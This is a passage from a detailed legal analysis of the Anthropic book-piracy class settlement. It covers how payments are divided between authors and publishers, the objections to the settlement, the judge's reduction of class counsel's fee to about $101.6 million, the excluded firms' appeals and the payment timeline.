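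Even if Pitts agrees with Anthropic, he may not end the lawsuit. Anthropic is mostly asking for a dismissal that would let the plaintiffs revise their complaint, and they could add more detail about when they learned of the downloads.

The 875 works would have brought about $2.7 million under the settlement, before fees and costs. At $150,000 each they would bring $131 million, and at the $750 minimum only about $656,000. To do better than the settlement, the plaintiffs would have to win an average of more than $3,100 per work, plus enough to cover the cost of several years of litigation.

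Pitts will hear the motion to dismiss on December 17, 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026), Anthropic filed that motion in October, and Pitts is also due to consider the company's request to delay the exchange of evidence about uploading until he rules on the motion. The rest of the factual evidence is due by June 30, 2027. Pitts has not set a trial date. PayAuthors' *Judge Pitts sets the schedule in the opt-out authors' BitTorrent suit* (2026) reports that he won't hold a conference to choose one until March 28, 2028, six months after Anthropic's last payment to the class is due.

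## What happened to objections about dividing the money and to demands beyond money?

An author and a publisher often hold rights in the same book, so owners who stayed in the settlement could still disagree over how to split the money. Some objectors thought the plan for dividing each payment favored publishers. Others made demands beyond money, such as the deletion of Anthropic's AI models. Judge Martínez-Olguín addressed both kinds of objection in a few lines of her July order. She had good grounds for refusing the demands on Anthropic, but she barely addressed the main complaint about publishers.

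### How do a book's owners share the payment?

Class counsel's *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* (2025) subtracts fees and costs from the Settlement Fund and divides the rest equally among claimed books, so unclaimed books raise the payment for the others. The novelist Courtney Milan used the April claims count to calculate a payment of $3,127 per book, in arithmetic that Writer Beware reproduced. The higher claims rate that class counsel reported in May would lower that to about $3,080, before interest.

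What each owner receives depends on the type of book and on any contract between them. These examples assume $3,000 per book, and the textbook contract is invented:

| Book | Author's share | Publisher's share |
|---|---|---|
| Novel still under contract | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| University press book with three co-authors | $500 each | $1,500 |
| Textbook whose contract gives the author 30% | $900 | $2,100 |
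| Novel whose rights have reverted to the author | $3,000 | $0 |
| Book a publisher commissioned as work for hire | $0 | $3,000 |

The even split in the first two rows is only a default. Any owner can ask for a different share on the claim form, but has to explain or document the reason.

Educational books have no default split because no single split is standard for them, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025). Their owners state in good faith what the contract gives them. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* adds that authors can say they don't know their share, but can't dispute whether their book counts as educational.

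Rights revert when a publisher returns them to the author, often because sales have fallen below a level set in the contract. The plan gives the whole payment to an author whose rights have reverted, but sets no date by which the reversion must have happened. The Authors Guild told authors that they keep the whole payment if the rights fully reverted before the infringement. An author who regained the rights in 2024 could therefore face a claim from a publisher that still held them when Anthropic downloaded the book.

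The Special Master, Theodore Cheng, decides disputes that the owners can't settle themselves. Suppose an author claims all $3,000 for a novel, saying the rights reverted in 2019, and the publisher claims half, saying they did not. The settlement administrator first tries to help them agree. If that fails, Cheng reviews the contract and any reversion letter and decides whether the author gets $3,000 or $1,500. The disputed money stays in escrow until he decides, the documents remain sealed, and neither side can appeal.

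Alsup was initially uneasy about having a special master decide these disputes instead of a judge. He accepted the arrangement provided that the notice explained it clearly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. Giving up the right to appeal is a loss for authors, but few would pay a lawyer to fight over $1,500 in federal court.

### What did Bishop and Ruden object to?

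Martínez-Olguín counted two objections to the plan, from Bishop and Ruden. According to the summary in her July order, they argued that the dispute process left out authors' agents and that Cheng would favor publishers. She answered that the court had carefully reviewed Cheng's credentials and his certification that he had no conflicts of interest.

Alsup had done that review in late 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup denies and criticizes Bartz book authors for changes* (2025) reported that his first choice, Naomi Jane Gray, apparently had a conflict. Class counsel then proposed Cheng, with Anthropic's agreement. Alsup at first refused because he thought $1,000 an hour was too much, but appointed Cheng after receiving a long declaration about possible conflicts.

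This reasonably answers a claim that Cheng is biased, but not the complaint about agents. That complaint was probably Ruden's, since her objection was on the docket by September 25, 2025, weeks before class counsel proposed Cheng. Agents often negotiate the contracts that determine an author's share, so they could be useful in a dispute. But Martínez-Olguín could have briefly explained that agents don't usually own any of the copyright, which is a good reason not to give them a formal role.

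Her answer also misses Bishop's main point. Class counsel had summarized the two objections in almost the same words, and in April Bishop told the judge that the summary was wrong. Bishop objected to the plan's presumption that publishers should get any of the money. Even if Cheng is perfectly neutral, an author who wants more than half has to start a new dispute against a publisher that has lawyers, without help from class counsel.

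Like Bishop and Ruden, two other objectors, George Burton and James Sills, argued that the plan was biased toward publishers, according to class counsel's motion for final approval. The judge listed Burton's and Sills's objections under other headings.

### Is the default split fair to authors?

Class counsel replied to Bishop that the even split is optional and any owner can claim the percentage their contract gives them. Alsup had approved the plan on the same basis, writing in his October opinion that most publishing contracts would probably lead to an even split anyway and that the claim form let every owner argue for a different one. Martínez-Olguín approved the plan without repeating this reasoning, though it would have been a better response to Bishop than Cheng's credentials were.

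Bishop went too far in claiming that authors are entitled to 100% of the money. A publisher with an exclusive license to print a book can itself sue for infringement. Many contracts also say how the author and publisher will share money recovered from infringers, usually equally.

Bishop also wrote that publishers had "inserted themselves" into the case. But according to Alsup's December memorandum, the authors' lawyers first proposed classes without publishers. Alsup then asked what would happen if an author had transferred all the rights to a publisher, and suggested a class of everyone who owned the right to reproduce a book.

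The same memorandum contains Bishop's best quotation, in which Alsup worried about a deal that class counsel wanted to "force down the throat of authors." Alsup said this at the first hearing, on September 8, and approved the plan with its optional split on September 25. Bishop offered the quotation as evidence that Alsup's view of the settlement had worsened by December, but Alsup's new criticisms that month were mainly about lawyers' fees.

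The default split still matters, even though it is optional. An owner who accepts half doesn't have to prove anything, but anyone who wants a different share has to upload the contract terms that support it, according to Hachette Book Group's *Anthropic Settlement Claims Process FAQs*. If a contract doesn't cover infringement, the publisher gets half unless the author objects, and the author may have trouble finding a clause to cite.

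If only the publisher files a claim, the administrator notifies the author, who then has at least 70 days to file too. An author who doesn't file can't challenge the split on the publisher's form, but still gets a check for the share listed there. If the author hasn't cashed the check by January 2028, 18 months after final approval, the money goes to the publisher.

Class counsel told the judge that "no mechanism" allowed publishers to claim authors' awards. A publisher can't take an author's share outright, but the plan includes an example in which the publisher receives an author's unclaimed $1,500. An author can also receive a publisher's unclaimed half, but a large publisher with staff to handle claims is much less likely to leave a check uncashed than an author who has moved or died. Bishop asked the judge to look at how many authors had filed claims, but the order gives only the number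 of books claimed.

### Why should publishers get anything?

Many authors resented sharing the money with publishers, whatever their contracts said, because they had written the books and three authors had brought the lawsuit. Writer Beware observed in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* that publishers had shown little interest in the case until they saw the size of the settlement.

Bloomsbury, which became the main example, announced that 14,087 of its titles were on the Works List, about 3% of the total. Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware multiplied the number of titles by $1,500 to estimate the company's share at $21 million. This rough estimate assumes that someone claims every title and that the even split applies to all of them. Bloomsbury's authors would together receive the same amount. The company's total is large because it has rights in thousands of books, while most of its authors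 have rights in only a few.

Publishers can point to their legal rights and to the sales they lost when Anthropic took books without paying. They also helped run the settlement, and by September 2025 thirteen of them, including Penguin Random House and Elsevier, had promised to give the administrator their authors' contact details. One reader of Writer Beware argued that fewer authors would have heard about the money without publishers, and that a half share was far more than authors usually get in royalties. Others replied that their publishers had never contacted them.

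The publishers' bargaining position may be a stronger argument for including them. If the plan had given publishers nothing, Bloomsbury alone could have withdrawn up to 14,087 books, for its authors as well as itself. That is nearly eight times as many as all the timely opt-outs combined. Anthropic could also cancel the deal if too many owners left. Giving authors all the money could easily have left many of them with nothing from the settlement. This makes some payment to publishers hard to avoid, though it doesn't prove that half is the right share.

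Strauss wrote that Amazon's publishing arm had given its rights in the settlement to its authors. She understood that it did this because of a possible conflict of interest, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

### Could the judge order Anthropic to do more?

Seventeen objectors wanted more than money and the destruction of the pirated files. Hale asked that the "fraudulently-gained" AI be deleted. Story and Burke-Garcia wanted a system for licensing books, and Stewart wanted Anthropic's models to credit authors in their output. DesJardins wanted an end to training on scanned books. Jacobson wanted Anthropic to disclose exactly how it had used each work.

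Martínez-Olguín replied that these requests went beyond the scope of the settlement. That is true but explains little, since the objectors were complaining about its scope. The fuller answer is the *Hanlon* rule against rewriting a settlement. The rule makes sense because a settlement is a contract, and a judge can't impose terms that one side never accepted. If the judge had added a licensing system, Anthropic could have abandoned the deal and gone to trial.

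A judge can still pressure the two sides by saying what approval would require. Alsup did this when he got them to agree that every listed book met the class criteria. He also required the notice to say that owners who had opted out could not demand payment for bringing a book back in. The agreement left the lawyers' fees to the court, so Martínez-Olguín could cut them without changing the deal.

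Bishop's request differed from the demands on Anthropic because the company would pay $1.5 billion however the owners divided it. The judge therefore had more freedom to ask for a new plan, though publishers would probably have wanted another chance to opt out.

For the other demands, her only real choice was whether to reject the whole settlement because it lacked them. That would have made sense if the class had a good chance of winning them at trial, but mostly it didn't:

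- **Deleting models:** Alsup had ruled that training was fair use. Destroying the pirated copies is a more natural remedy for the piracy claim, and the settlement already requires it.
- **Ending training on scanned books:** The authors had lost this issue before they settled.
- **Crediting authors:** US copyright law gives book authors no general right to credit, and the lawsuit wasn't about what the models produced.
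- **Licensing:** A court could award damages for past copying, but it would be unlikely to design a licensing market for the future.

Jacobson's request is harder to dismiss because a trial would have made more of the evidence public. The settlement therefore deprived authors of a chance to learn what Anthropic had done with their books.

### What do the destruction clause and the training assurance cover?

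Anthropic has to certify in writing that it has destroyed its LibGen and PiLiMi files. Sills wanted it to destroy every book its models use, but the class covered only those two libraries. Anthropic may keep even the pirated files for years, because there is an exception for files it is legally required to preserve. Authors who opted out are suing over the same downloads, so the company probably needs to keep the files as evidence until those cases end.

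The clause covers copies of books and doesn't mention models. Martínez-Olguín relied instead on Anthropic's statement that it did not train its commercial models on either library. If this is true, deleting Claude would not undo any use of those files. Hale's objection is stronger for unreleased models, which the statement doesn't cover.

One objector, Liz Hyder, disputed the statement, arguing that an Anthropic model "outputs entire books." Class counsel answered that Hyder had not identified a pirated book that the model reproduced. Such an example would not have settled the question, because Anthropic could have trained the model on a scanned copy of the same book. Class counsel were in a better position than Hyder to check, because the two sides had agreed on a procedure for inspecting training data during the lawsuit. The judge quoted the statement as Anthropic's own and made no finding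 that it was true.

### Was the release too narrow or too broad?

Story complained that the release was too narrow, which is an odd objection from a class member because the release lists what class members give up. Martínez-Olguín answered that they benefit from giving up less.

She was right, though Story may have wanted something else. Story also asked for a licensing system, which a settlement that deals only with the past doesn't provide. Dan Conway, who heads the UK's Publishers Association, made a similar point in a statement published by the International Publishers Association. He welcomed the settlement but called it "fundamentally limited" because it did not establish that AI companies must license the books they train on. A broader release would not have fixed this, and authors would only have lost more claims, unless Anthropic also paid for future use.

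Sappington made the opposite objection, that the release would stop authors from suing over the continued use of models already trained on their books. In response, class counsel cited Anthropic's statement about its training data and the release's cutoff date. The judge agreed that the release did not affect claims over outputs or future conduct.

The order doesn't settle whether the release covers a model's continued operation. Suppose Anthropic trained a model on a scanned copy of a listed book in 2024 and still sells access to that model in 2027. The author has released any claim over the training but not over a passage that the model reproduces. If the author sued over the model's continued operation, Anthropic could call that a consequence of the released training, while the author could call it new conduct. The question may matter little in practice while Alsup's fair use ruling stands,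 but it would matter more if a higher court disagreed with him about training.

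## Were the lawyers' fees excessive?

Eight objectors complained that class counsel wanted too much money or would get it too soon. Objectors had called the lawyers' pay far too high and the payments to class members a "pittance," according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026). Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled all eight in her July order. But in the same order she found that the $187.5 million class counsel requested would be a "windfall," and cut it to $101,561,111.

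The rulings are consistent because the judge set the fee first and then overruled the objections "in light of the reduced award." Several objectors therefore got some of what they wanted even though their objections were overruled. Miles had thought the lawyers should get at most 15% of the fund, and they got less than 7%. Class counsel's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys' Fees* (Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, 2026) quotes Story calling the fee "disconnected from actual workload requirements." The judge cut the fee for a very similar reason.

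Her other answer to the objectors was weaker. She wrote that their basic complaint was that the lawyers could have won more for the class, and that the objectors did not appreciate the risk the lawyers had taken. This fairly describes the objection from Sappington, who wanted to cut the fee by 98.8%, the amount by which the settlement supposedly fell short of the maximum damages. If class counsel had requested 25% of the fund, as Sappington assumed, the cut would have left them $4.5 million, about a sixth of the value they put on their time. But her description doesn't fit Story's point about workload or Bond's about when the lawyers should collect.

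### How did the request shrink?

The settlement agreement allowed class counsel to request up to 25% of the fund, a limit also given in the notice to class members. In December 2025, class counsel asked for 20%, or $300 million, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsel file motion for attorneys fees* (2025) reported. They wanted $225 million for themselves and $75 million for three firms that the court had never appointed.

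Anthropic opposed the $75 million request, for which it saw "scant justification" (Lidgett, 2025, *Nonclass Attys' $75M Fee Request Too High, Anthropic Says*). The company took no position on exactly how much class counsel should get, but suggested basing their fee on hours worked instead of a percentage (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025, *Anthropic objects to attorneys' fees for Non-Class Counsel*).

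Anthropic had no direct financial interest in the size of the fees, because it could not get any of the money back. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser argued that Anthropic wanted to discourage good lawyers from suing it again. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether $300 million was reasonable.

Judge Alsup criticized the request in a memorandum on December 23. In March 2026, class counsel dropped the $75 million and lowered their own request to $187.5 million, or 12.5% of the fund. Legal Era's *Lawyers behind $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement cut fee bid* attributed the change to objections from Anthropic and both judges. Anthropic and the judges therefore seem to have done more than the objectors to bring the fee down.

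| Stage | Fee | Share of the fund | Cost per claimed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum under the agreement | $375 million | 25% | $851 |
| Request in December 2025 | $300 million | 20% | $681 |
| Request in March 2026 | $187.5 million | 12.5% | $426 |
| Award in July 2026 | $101.6 million | 6.8% | $231 |

The last column divides each fee by the 440,490 works that class members had claimed by mid-April.

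### A percentage or an hourly fee?

Class action lawyers usually work without pay until they win or settle, so the court decides afterward what their work was worth. It can award them a percentage of the fund, or it can multiply the hours they reasonably worked by reasonable hourly rates to get a figure called the lodestar. It can then scale the lodestar up or down by a multiplier that accounts for factors such as the result, the quality of the work and the risk of earning nothing.

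The two methods can produce very different fees when a class is large. Suppose a firm does work worth $1 million at its normal rates and wins $8 million. A 25% fee pays it $2 million, a multiplier of 2. If the class is a hundred times larger and the firm wins $800 million with the same work, a 25% fee pays it $200 million, a multiplier of 200.

The Ninth Circuit treats 25% as the normal starting point, but in *Bluetooth* it told judges to lower the percentage or switch to the lodestar if 25% of a very large fund would produce "windfall profits" given the hours worked. In *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (2002), the court required judges to justify any percentage by the circumstances of the case. It repeated in *In re Optical Disk Drive Products Antitrust Litigation* (2020) that the 25% figure may be "of little assistance" in cases involving a megafund, as lawyers often call a fund of more than $100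 million.

The Ninth Circuit has also refused to require that the percentage fall as the fund grows, so Martínez-Olguín could have awarded 12.5% if she had found good reasons for it.

Class counsel's best argument was that they had helped create the large class, whereas a megafund windfall usually comes from a large class that the lawyers did nothing to create. Their original complaint was about Books3. They said they learned of the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads only by forcing Anthropic to hand over evidence, after the company had tried to limit discovery to its commercially released models. They then had to compile the Works List. At the May hearing, they called the settlement "the creation of class counsel," according to *Authors' Attys Call Anthropic's $1.5B IP Deal Their 'Creation'* (Varona, 2026).

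Martínez-Olguín answered in a footnote that any adequate class counsel should uncover the full extent of the wrongdoing. That understates the importance of what these lawyers found. Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, so without the other two libraries there might have been no class settlement. But the discovery doesn't justify a fee that grows with every book. Once the lawyers knew about the downloads, proving that Anthropic had made them took roughly the same work whether it had taken 50,000 registered books or 500,000. A longer Works List took more work, but the lodestar already includes those hours.

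Rubenstein (2025), in *Declaration of Professor William B. Rubenstein*, raised a more general objection to paying lawyers by the hour. He warned that cutting a fee because the multiplier is high encourages lawyers with a good early offer to prolong the case. He is a Harvard law professor and the author of a leading treatise on class actions, and class counsel paid him a flat fee for his opinion.

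He compared the case with nine others that had produced funds of at least $1 billion. The lawyers in those cases worked between 37,466 and 677,000 hours. He put the hours in this case at 26,191, which apparently included some work by firms the court had not appointed. That works out to about $57,300 recovered for the class per hour worked, more than three times the median for the other nine.

The judge replied that a multiplier can reward efficiency too, quoting a 2017 fee ruling in the Volkswagen diesel case. But a multiplier does this only if judges set it higher for efficient lawyers, because at a fixed multiplier of 3.75, a firm that doubles its hours doubles its fee. Her award partly reflects this, since she chose a multiplier near the top of what she considered the normal range.

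### How did she reach $101,561,111?

By December 1, 2025, the two firms had worked 22,490.6 hours. They expected to work another 11,891 through February 2027, for a total of 34,381.6. Their rates ran from $550 to $2,250 an hour, and the judge found the rates and the hours reasonable.

The firms' lodestar was $27,082,963, an average of about $788 an hour. Dividing the $187.5 million request by the lodestar gives a multiplier of 6.92. Martínez-Olguín thought this was far too high and chose 3.75 instead:

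$27,082,963 × 3.75 = $101,561,111

This comes to about $2,953 for every hour, as Authors Alliance calculated. The request would have paid about $5,450 an hour.

The judge then checked the resulting fee as a percentage of the settlement fund. She found the figure, nearly 6.8%, reasonable because fees in the cases listed in *Vizcaino* ranged from 2.8% to 40%. Almost any fee would fall within that range, including the one she had just rejected.

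The judge could have reached the same figure with the percentage method by comparing the result with the lodestar, as the Ninth Circuit encourages, and lowering the percentage to 6.8%. The fee therefore depended more on how large a multiplier she would accept than on which method she chose.

### What did lawyers get in other cases?

The judge cited four cases from the Northern District of California as comparisons:

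| Case | Fund | Multiplier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook user privacy (2023) | $725 million | 1.99 | The judge awarded 25% of the fund |
| High-tech employees (2015) | $415 million | 2.5 | The judge rejected a multiplier of 4.8 and awarded 9.8% of the fund |
| *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo* (2015) | $203 million | 5.5 | The lawyers had won a trial and defended two appeals |
| College athletes (2025) | $1.976 billion | 3.3 or 3.4 | The judge awarded 20% of the fund |
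| Anthropic, requested | $1.5 billion | 6.92 | 12.5% of the fund |
| Anthropic, awarded | $1.5 billion | 3.75 | 6.8% of the fund |

This Facebook case was about the sharing of users' data, not the face scans discussed earlier. Martínez-Olguín put the settlement fund at $750 million, but class counsel's figure of $725 million is correct.

The lawyers in the Anthropic case received a smaller share of the fund than those in the Facebook, high-tech and college athletes' cases. Their multiplier was higher than in any of those cases because they had worked far fewer hours for each dollar they recovered.

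Class counsel thought the college athletes' case was the closest match. Judge Claudia Wilken had awarded $395.2 million there without comparing the award to the lodestar. Martínez-Olguín responded that, by class counsel's own account at the hearing, the multiplier in that case was only 3.3 or 3.4. That was a good answer, because the athletes' lawyers received almost four times as much money but had also done much more work.

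*Gutierrez*, a case about overdraft fees, was a better precedent for class counsel because Alsup had given Lieff Cabraser itself a multiplier of 5.5. But the firm had taken that case through a trial and two appeals, whereas the authors settled with Anthropic three months before trial. Even a multiplier of 5.5 would have produced a fee of about $149 million, well below what class counsel requested.

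The high-tech case was about an alleged agreement among technology companies not to recruit each other's workers. Class counsel pointed out that the Justice Department had already investigated the companies, which made the case less risky. The authors' lawyers had no government investigation to build on. This is a reason to give them more than 2.5, but it doesn't justify a figure close to 6.92.

The judge compared the fee only with awards in the Ninth Circuit, and courts elsewhere have been more generous. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser cited multipliers of 8.3 in Massachusetts and 15.6 in Pennsylvania, though those came from much smaller funds of $350 million and $100 million. They also cited a 25% fee from the $2.67 billion Blue Cross settlement. Those decisions did not bind her, though the firms could reasonably have hoped for a larger fee from another judge.

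The figures from the lawyers' own expert, Rubenstein, did not help them much. He reported that the average multiplier was about 2 across all class actions and 3.2 in those with larger funds. He listed 60 cases with multipliers of 5 or more, some as high as 19. But he did not claim the list was representative, and he acknowledged the original request was at the high end. He also noted that the averages could be too low, because lawyers are more likely to disclose a multiplier when it is small.

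### Was 3.75 the right multiplier?

Martínez-Olguín gave four reasons for raising the lodestar: the lawyers were good, they had won a lot for the class, they had risked earning nothing, and the issues were new and difficult. She added that multipliers in the Ninth Circuit generally range from 1 to 4.

There were good reasons for a high multiplier. The two firms had put more than $20 million of time into a type of case that nobody had won before. Rubenstein also pointed to the unusual double risk that Anthropic could afford an expensive defense but might not have been able to pay a very large verdict. But he was wrong that the lawyers had prevailed "at each critical juncture," because they lost on training and on scanning.

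The evidence for the range of 1 to 4 is limited. It comes from a survey attached to *Vizcaino*, which covered settlements of $50 million to $200 million between 1996 and 2001. The Ninth Circuit upheld a multiplier of 3.65 in *Vizcaino*, which supports 3.75 better than the survey does, though the fund in that case was only about $97 million.

The judge also didn't explain why she chose 3.75 rather than 3 or 4. Each whole point of the multiplier adds $27.1 million to the fee, or about $61 per claimed work. If she had used Rubenstein's large-fund average of 3.2, the fee would have been about $86.7 million. She rejected 6.92 as "far outside" the range for megafund cases in the circuit, but her own figure is well above the two examples she gave, 1.99 and 2.5.

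A stronger criticism is that about a third of the hours were projections. By mid-March 2026 the firms had worked 5,138.5 of the 11,891 projected hours, leaving about a fifth of the total still to be worked. At the May hearing they put the lodestar for work already done at about $22 million, according to Authors Alliance. The award is about 4.6 times that amount, a multiplier above the judge's normal range.

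Counting future work is not unusual, and the judge in the Facebook privacy case did it. The lawyers still had to help class members with claims and handle disputes between authors and publishers. But a multiplier is partly a reward for risk, and administering a $1.5 billion settlement is much less risky than suing to get one. About $5 million of the lodestar was for work after the hearing. Applying the 3.75 multiplier to that amount adds about $14 million to what the lawyers would have earned at their normal rates, or $32 per claimed work. The judge could have applied a lower multiplier to those hours, but she didn't discuss doing so.

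Martínez-Olguín protected the class in case its lawyers had inflated the projection of their time. She accepted their offer to leave 10% of their fee, about $10.2 million, unpaid until they filed a final accounting of the payments to class members. She also ordered them to report if their actual time, at 2025 rates, was worth less than $27,082,963. If it was, she can reduce the fee by some or all of the amount held back.

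At a multiplier of 3.75, that is enough to correct a lodestar shortfall of up to 10%. If the lawyers had stopped work after the hearing, the fee would have been about $19 million too high, and she could have recovered only a little more than half of the excess. That is unlikely, since class counsel expected to meet or exceed their estimate. A bigger weakness may be that the arrangement gives them a reason to keep billing until they reach the estimate.

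The award is generous, especially for the later work, but it is within the bounds of what courts in the circuit have allowed. The $187.5 million request was outside those bounds, and the $225 million that class counsel first wanted for themselves was even further outside them.

### When do the lawyers collect?

The agreement already does what Bond asked, because it ties each installment of the fee to Anthropic's payments into the fund.

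Alsup had understood class counsel to promise more than the agreement required. He wrote in October 2025 that they would collect their fees in step with the money "paid out of [the fund] to class members." Martínez-Olguín cited both the agreement and this promise without noting that they differ. If an appeal stops payments to the class while Anthropic keeps paying into the fund, the agreement would let the lawyers collect before their clients, but under the promise they would have to wait.

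### Why did three firms get nothing?

The December request included $75 million for Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard, which worked with authors, and for Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, which worked with publishers. Class counsel called the firms "coordination counsel," but Alsup called them "interlopers" in his December memorandum.

At the first settlement hearing, in September 2025, the judge complained that class counsel had enlisted an "army" of lawyers and said he would not pay "add-on" attorneys from the fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement*. When class counsel asked to raise the subject again later, he softened this slightly, saying that the answer was "probably never" and that the extra firms were working at their own risk.

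Before the second hearing, Alsup asked whether anyone was paying or expected to pay any other lawyer for work on the case. Class counsel answered that no lawyer on the plaintiffs' side would receive anything except what the court awarded. They did not mention their plan to ask for a third more than their own fee and pass the extra on. Alsup learned of it from the December request.

The request was also hard to follow. Class counsel described it as a 20% fee "to Class Counsel" with a multiplier of 9.32. Alsup worked out from the attached declarations that class counsel wanted 15% for themselves, at a multiplier of about 8, and 5% for the other firms, at multipliers of about 11, 14 and 96. He also found a plan to share $137,431.40 with two more firms that had worked for a textbook authors' association.

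He gave several reasons for paying the outside firms nothing:

- **Duplication:** Class counsel could and should have done most of the work themselves.
- **Conflicts of interest:** The court had never examined whether the firms had any.
- **Unequal treatment:** If a publisher's own lawyers were paid from the fund, the rest of the class would be covering that publisher's legal bill.
- **Notice:** The notice had not told class members that these firms would ask for money.

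Alsup's most serious concern was that class counsel might have promised the firms large fees for persuading publishers and authors to stay in the settlement, so that Anthropic would not cancel it. He had no proof of such a bargain, but he saw a "genuine danger" of one. He ordered every firm to disclose its fee agreements by December 30. He also suggested that his successor extend the opt-out deadline and consider appointing someone to investigate.

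Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser said that all the firms had declared they had no agreement to share fees with any party or class member. The court extended the opt-out deadline, and class counsel posted the memorandum and their declarations on the settlement website. The July order doesn't mention an investigation. The declarations are evidence against a secret deal, but they came from the firms Alsup wanted investigated.

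Class counsel stopped asking for the $75 million but, to preserve the issue, still defended the firms' work. They cited the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision on fees in the Volkswagen case, which recognized that lawyers the court has not appointed can sometimes earn a fee from the fund. The decision only partly helped them, because the Ninth Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal to pay the lawyers who had requested fees.

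They also corrected a factual error by Alsup, who had written that Cowan DeBaets did not appear in the case until the day before the first settlement hearing. The court had admitted one of the firm's partners to the case in September 2024, a month after the authors sued. Class counsel said the firm had advised on fair use and copyright ownership before the court certified a class or appointed class counsel.

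Cowan DeBaets has the best claim of the three, because it's hard to say that it intruded on class counsel's role before anyone held it. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak joined after the court had chosen two firms, and anything they did after the September hearing was at their own risk. They said that class counsel had approached them, and that they had helped with the Works List and prepared publishers to testify. Even if that work was useful, it would not justify multipliers of 11 or more.

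Martínez-Olguín dealt with all three in a footnote, adopting Alsup's reasons without discussing the Volkswagen decision or the correction about Cowan DeBaets. The firms have since appealed. Her ruling saved the class nothing beyond the reduction class counsel had already made in March, but awarding the full $75 million would have cost about $170 per claimed work.

### Expenses and the authors' awards

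Lawyers can also recover what they spent on a case. Class counsel asked for $2,975,197.46 for experts, mediation, legal research and similar costs. The judge awarded $2,635,197.46, leaving out $340,000 that the unappointed firms had contributed. This was stricter than refusing them a fee, because if the money paid for experts the class needed, the class benefited no matter who contributed it. But the $340,000 comes to less than a dollar per claimed work.

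She also set aside $18,220,000 for future costs, including about $15 million for JND, the settlement administrator. Golomski had objected to this reserve, and Smith thought class counsel should forfeit their expenses if the Works List contained errors. Martínez-Olguín overruled both objections because neither objector had shown that any particular cost was unreasonable. She cited a data breach settlement in which administration cost $23 million out of a $115 million fund. JND's estimate is about 1% of the Anthropic fund.

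Even so, she seems to have shared some of Golomski's unease. Class counsel can't spend any of the reserve without her approval. Each request has to itemize and explain the costs and compare them with costs in other cases. Class counsel told her in May that unspent money would go back to the class. If they spent none of it, the payment for each claimed work would rise by about $41.

The three class representatives had asked for $50,000 each for their work on the case. The judge called the amount "unreasonable" and awarded $15,000 each, although no objector had opposed the request.

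Class counsel had cited larger awards, including $80,000 and $120,000 in the high-tech case. Martínez-Olguín answered that the workers in that case had risked retaliation from their employers, and that the authors had not shown a similar risk. The authors had, however, sat for depositions, traveled to hearings, edited the claim form and helped negotiate the settlement. Anthropic sent Bartz alone 230 statements to admit or deny.

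Authors Alliance calculated that a class representative's $15,000 award would pay for about five hours of class counsel's time at the rate the judge approved. A representative who expects a large bonus may accept a settlement that is bad for everyone else, which is a good reason to keep these awards modest, though the judge didn't mention it. But $50,000 was unlikely to have corrupted a $1.5 billion negotiation, and reducing the three awards saved only 24 cents per claimed work.

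### How much is left for each book?

Courtney Milan's figure of $3,127 per book, which Writer Beware reproduced, comes from subtracting everything the judge approved from the fund:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement Fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000.00 |
| Class counsel's fee | −$101,561,111.00 |
| Past expenses | −$2,635,197.46 |
| Reserve for future costs | −$18,220,000.00 |
| Awards to the class representatives | −$45,000.00 |
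| **Left for class members** | **$1,377,538,691.54** |
| **Per work, for 440,490 claimed works** | **$3,127.28** |

Reducing the fee from $187.5 million to $101.6 million added about $195 to each payment, or about $98 for an author who splits the money evenly with a publisher. A publisher claiming half the payment for 10,000 books gains almost $1 million.

This may help explain why only eight people objected to the fee. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser argued that the small number showed support for their request, since the class includes large companies that could easily have objected. But most authors had only a few hundred dollars at stake, and the largest publishers had worked with the lawyers who wanted a share of the fee.

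## What have the appeals and payments done since the ruling?

Three law firms that Judge Martínez-Olguín had refused to pay appealed her July order by the August 19, 2026 deadline. No class member did, according to class counsel's *Status Report* (2026) of September 2, though one objector sent the court a request to appeal a few days late. An appeal against the settlement would have delayed payments to authors, but an appeal about lawyers' fees does not.

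### What could an appeal change?

The Supreme Court held in *Devlin v. Scardelletti* (2002) that a class member who objected to a settlement can appeal its approval without first becoming a formal party to the case. The Ninth Circuit can uphold the approval or set it aside, but, like the trial judge, it can't rewrite the deal. If it sets the approval aside, the trial judge might approve the same deal again with better reasons, or the two sides might renegotiate or go to trial.

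Under *Hanlon*, the Ninth Circuit overturns a settlement approval only for a clear abuse of discretion, which usually means the judge applied the wrong legal test or relied on facts that were plainly wrong. An objector can't win by showing only that another judge might have held out for $3 billion.

The July order was more vulnerable on appeal for its explanations than for its result. In *Dennis v. Kellogg* (2012), the Ninth Circuit required trial judges to give a reasoned response to every objection that isn't frivolous. Martínez-Olguín wrote only one sentence about group registrations, so Pinder might have persuaded the Ninth Circuit to require a fuller explanation, but she did not appeal in time. Bishop's complaint about publishers also received little explanation, but Bishop was outside the class and probably had no right to appeal.

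### When did the settlement take effect?

JND can pay class members after the Effective Date, which falls one business day after the time to appeal runs out or any appeals end. Appeals "solely with respect to the Fee Award and/or service awards" do not delay that date. Class counsel and Anthropic agree that this exception applies to the law firms' appeals, which would make the Effective Date August 20.

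The exception makes sense because Anthropic owes $1.5 billion no matter how the lawyers divide their fees. Without it, a law firm disputing its fees could delay payments for hundreds of thousands of books, perhaps for a year or more, and demand something in return for dropping its appeal.

The agreement required JND to send payments within 28 days of the Effective Date, which meant by September 17, but allowed class counsel to choose a later date. They chose November 15 because the owners of each book first had to check one another's claims.

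### What do the three law firms want?

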